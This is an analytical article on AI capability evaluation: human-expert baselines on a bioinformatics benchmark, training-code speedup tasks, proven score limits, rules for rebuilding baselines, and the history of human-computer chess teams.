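Anthropic doesn't say whether the specialists could use AI. They answered "from scratch", which could describe work done with or without a coding agent. So we can't tell from the result whether the model exceeded what people can do with current tools or only what they can do unaided.

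Five specialists are also a small panel. If a share $q$ of qualified specialists could solve a question, the chance that five chosen at random all fail is:

$$P(\text{nobody solves it}) = (1 - q)^5$$

If one specialist in five could solve a question, the chance that all five members of a panel would fail it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* also cautions that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the 23 questions that this panel did not.

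Some unsolved questions were probably unsolvable. The panel originally failed on 27 questions, four of which Anthropic found faulty and removed. By July 2026, it had removed six more after outside feedback, along with three of the 76 that specialists had solved. In total, it removed 37% of the unsolved questions and 4% of the solved ones. Each question's author had to submit a worked analysis proving that the data contained the relevant signal, but an author who knows the answer can confirm a signal much more easily than a solver can find it.

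The removals make progress on the hard questions look faster than it was. Opus 5 scored 49.4% on the 17 that remained, compared with Mythos Preview's 29.6% on the original 23. With five attempts per question, Mythos Preview's score corresponds to 34 correct answers out of 115. If all 34 were on questions that Anthropic later kept, its score on those 17 would have been 40%. About half of the apparent 20-point gain could therefore come from the change in questions. The remaining half would still be a large gain in three months.

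Success on the hard questions was also less reliable. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse how consistently each model solved each question, and judged the analysis sound. Of the specialist-solved questions that Claude Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of its five attempts. On the questions nobody had solved, that share fell to 44%, and it got another 44% right only once or twice. Lucky guesses may explain some of these occasional successes. If a question has ten plausible answers, five random guesses will include the right one 41% of the time. Averaging over all the attempts, as Anthropic does for its headline scores, reduces the effect of guessing, because a guesser would average only 10%.

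Results on the same benchmark are also evidence against treating the baseline as a floor. Opus 5 scored 90.1% on the questions that at least one specialist had solved, so about a tenth of its attempts at them failed. In separate tests, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly stated their wrong answers with confidence. A biologist who relied on the model's high average would have trouble telling which answers to check.

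Vals AI's figures also provide some independent confirmation. Anthropic's two scores for Opus 5 combine to 82.4% over the 90 remaining questions, while Vals AI measured 79.3% using a different harness and counting refusals as failures.

Anthropic describes its current models as on par with human experts, but these scores are hard to compare with an individual expert's because the 76 solved questions are the panel's combined total. If only one specialist in five solved each of them, the average specialist would have scored 15% on the 99 questions. If every specialist solved all 76, the average would be 77%. A model that scored 60% would be far better than the average specialist in the first case and clearly worse in the second.

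### How far a fourfold speedup was from the limit

Unlike questions with right answers, Anthropic's training-code task has no known maximum score. A model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times as fast by April 2026. The later Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reached about 70 times.

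If the original code took 100 minutes, the researcher's version would take 25 minutes and Mythos Preview's just under two minutes. An evaluator who treated a 4-fold speedup as the ceiling in May 2025 would have thought Opus 4 was three quarters of the way to that ceiling.

The 4-fold figure describes what one skilled researcher achieves in a working day, so Mythos Preview's 52-fold result doesn't make it 13 times as good as a skilled researcher. Anthropic gives no figure for a month's work or for a day's work with a coding agent. On the kernel task, going from one hour to eight raised the expected speedup from 4-fold to 200-fold, so more time might change this comparison a lot too.

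The starting code matters as much as the time limit. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed. It has since introduced a harder version of the task that starts from code it had already optimized. On that version, Mythos 5 averaged an 8.4-fold speedup and Opus 5 averaged 14.2-fold, so Anthropic's optimized code was at least 14 times slower than it could have been.

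The harder version also separates models better. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are almost level when they start from inefficient code, but Opus 5's average speedup is 70% larger than Mythos 5's when they start from optimized code. For both versions, Anthropic lists four to eight hours as the human equivalent of a speedup of more than 4-fold. That is probably too short for the harder version, since a person would presumably find a fourfold gain harder once somebody had already made the obvious improvements.

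### What a proven limit adds

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that no solution can beat a certain score. Suppose a delivery company needs the shortest round trip through 200 addresses. Engineers working with a coding agent find a route of 1,080 km, and the model under test finds one of 1,050 km. Without such a proof, the company knows that the model's route is 2.8% shorter but not whether a 700 km route exists.

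Now suppose a proof shows that the shortest possible route is 1,000 km. The share of the gap between the reference and the optimum that the model has closed is:

$$\frac{1{,}080 - 1{,}050}{1{,}080 - 1{,}000} = \frac{30}{80} = 37.5\%$$

This resembles a normalized score, but the top of the scale is a proven limit instead of the best result found so far. The company also learns that further work can save at most 50 km per trip, so it can decide whether to pay for another month of searching.

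A proof of this kind doesn't require checking every route. Any round trip with one leg removed still connects all the addresses, so every round trip is at least as long as the shortest network of roads that connects them. A computer can find that network quickly. If that network is 900 km long, every round trip is at least 900 km.

This simple bound is usually too low, because a van can't drive most such networks without doubling back. Measured against 900 km, the model has closed only 30 km of the 180 km gap, or 17%. More elaborate proofs can raise the bound to, say, 1,000 km, and the figure rises to 37.5% although the model's route hasn't changed. If nobody has found a route of exactly 1,000 km, the true optimum may be longer, and the model may have closed more than 37.5% of the gap but not less, because a bound that is too low can only make a solution look worse than it is.

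Bounds also help when the model used to build the reference is related to the model under test, because the 1,000 km limit doesn't depend on either model and other people can check the proof.

Most tasks in capability evaluations have no proven maximum score, but evaluators can sometimes measure a useful upper score. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The scale ran from the weaker model's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

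An agent that closed 25% of the gap would have beaten the human baseline, but without the upper score, nobody would have known that three quarters of the gap remained. The upper score is only a measurement, though, so a better training method might exceed it. It also applies only to the models in the experiment, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### When to rebuild a baseline

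Unlike a proven limit, a human-AI baseline can go out of date within weeks as better tools appear. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. By 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had overtaken Opus 5 in Vals AI's BioMysteryBench ranking.

They led by less than two points, so a baseline built with Opus 5 in July would still have been close to the best score. Its cost would have become outdated much faster. Vals AI put the average cost per question at $3.29 for Opus 5 and $0.37 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a fixed budget would have covered almost nine attempts with the newer model for each one with Opus 5.

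Every human-AI baseline should therefore have a date and a rule for replacing it. The utility might rebuild its reference every six months, or sooner if a new agent working alone beats the old agent by more than the margin on a few test grids. It should fix the rule in advance, because a developer that can choose when to rebuild could keep an outdated, easy baseline until its model has passed.

When evaluators replace a reference, they need to run the old and new versions on the same test. Suppose the utility's January reference scored 0.62 on the fifth year of records, and a new one built in July scores 0.70 on the sixth. Better tools may explain the improvement, but so may an easier year. The utility reruns the January program on the sixth year, and it scores 0.66:

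$$\underbrace{0.70 - 0.62}_{\text{total change: } 0.08} = \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.66)}_{\text{better program: } 0.04} + \underbrace{(0.66 - 0.62)}_{\text{easier year: } 0.04}$$

Only half of the improvement came from the new program. For a fair comparison, the utility should also fit both programs to the same past records. If the July program's forecasts used the fifth year, the utility should refit the January program with that year too.

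A model that scores 0.68 on the sixth year beats the January program by 0.02 and trails the July program by 0.02, so the utility should report both comparisons.

Scores from different editions of Anthropic's capability index are not comparable. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic recalculates that number for every model whenever it adds new benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, so a reader who compared the two documents would have ranked Mythos 5.1 lower. But Anthropic also recalculated Opus 5 at 160.7 in September, which puts Mythos 5.1 slightly ahead. The uncertainty around each score is several points, so neither order means much.

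Evaluators who rebuild a baseline can still compare systems against a fixed standard by running the old program. Building a reference for a new task in the old way is harder, because the developer may have withdrawn the model the engineers used. Evaluators who expect to need that comparison should build references for a few spare tasks while the old model is still available.

Dropping an easy test loses information. Recent models have beaten the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's AI research tasks, so Anthropic stopped relying on these tasks to judge risk and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. That makes sense for judging risk, since passing the tasks no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. But the training-code task has no maximum score, and its harder version still separated Mythos 5 from Opus 5. Without a result for Mythos 5.1, outsiders can't extend the series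 that began at 3-fold in May 2025.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess has a much longer record of people competing with and alongside computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. But in 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew matches against leading programs. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by four points to two. Computers therefore overtook the best players sometime between 1997 and 2006, depending on how much weight one match is given.

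People could still improve on computers' play during this period. In 2005, two American amateurs won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They used several chess programs and beat grandmasters who also had computers. The strongest available chess baseline at the time would have been a human-computer team, and its members' skill at using the programs would have mattered more than their chess ratings.

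That advantage eventually disappeared, but it's hard to say when. Chess enthusiasts disagree about whether teams were still better than programs alone between about 2010 and 2017. Some accounts choose 2017 because DeepMind announced that December that its program AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, another leading program, without losing. But no human-computer team took part, so the match doesn't show whether a person could still have improved either program's play. A direct test would pit a team against the same program working alone, over many games because most games at that level end in a draw.

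Evaluators who rebuild a human-AI baseline should therefore run the agent alone each time, even if people clearly improved its results the year before. Chess doesn't show how soon this will matter for other work, because the rules of chess stay the same and both players see the whole board. The utility's grid keeps gaining solar panels and losing factories, and its engineers may hear about a factory closure weeks before it appears in the demand records.
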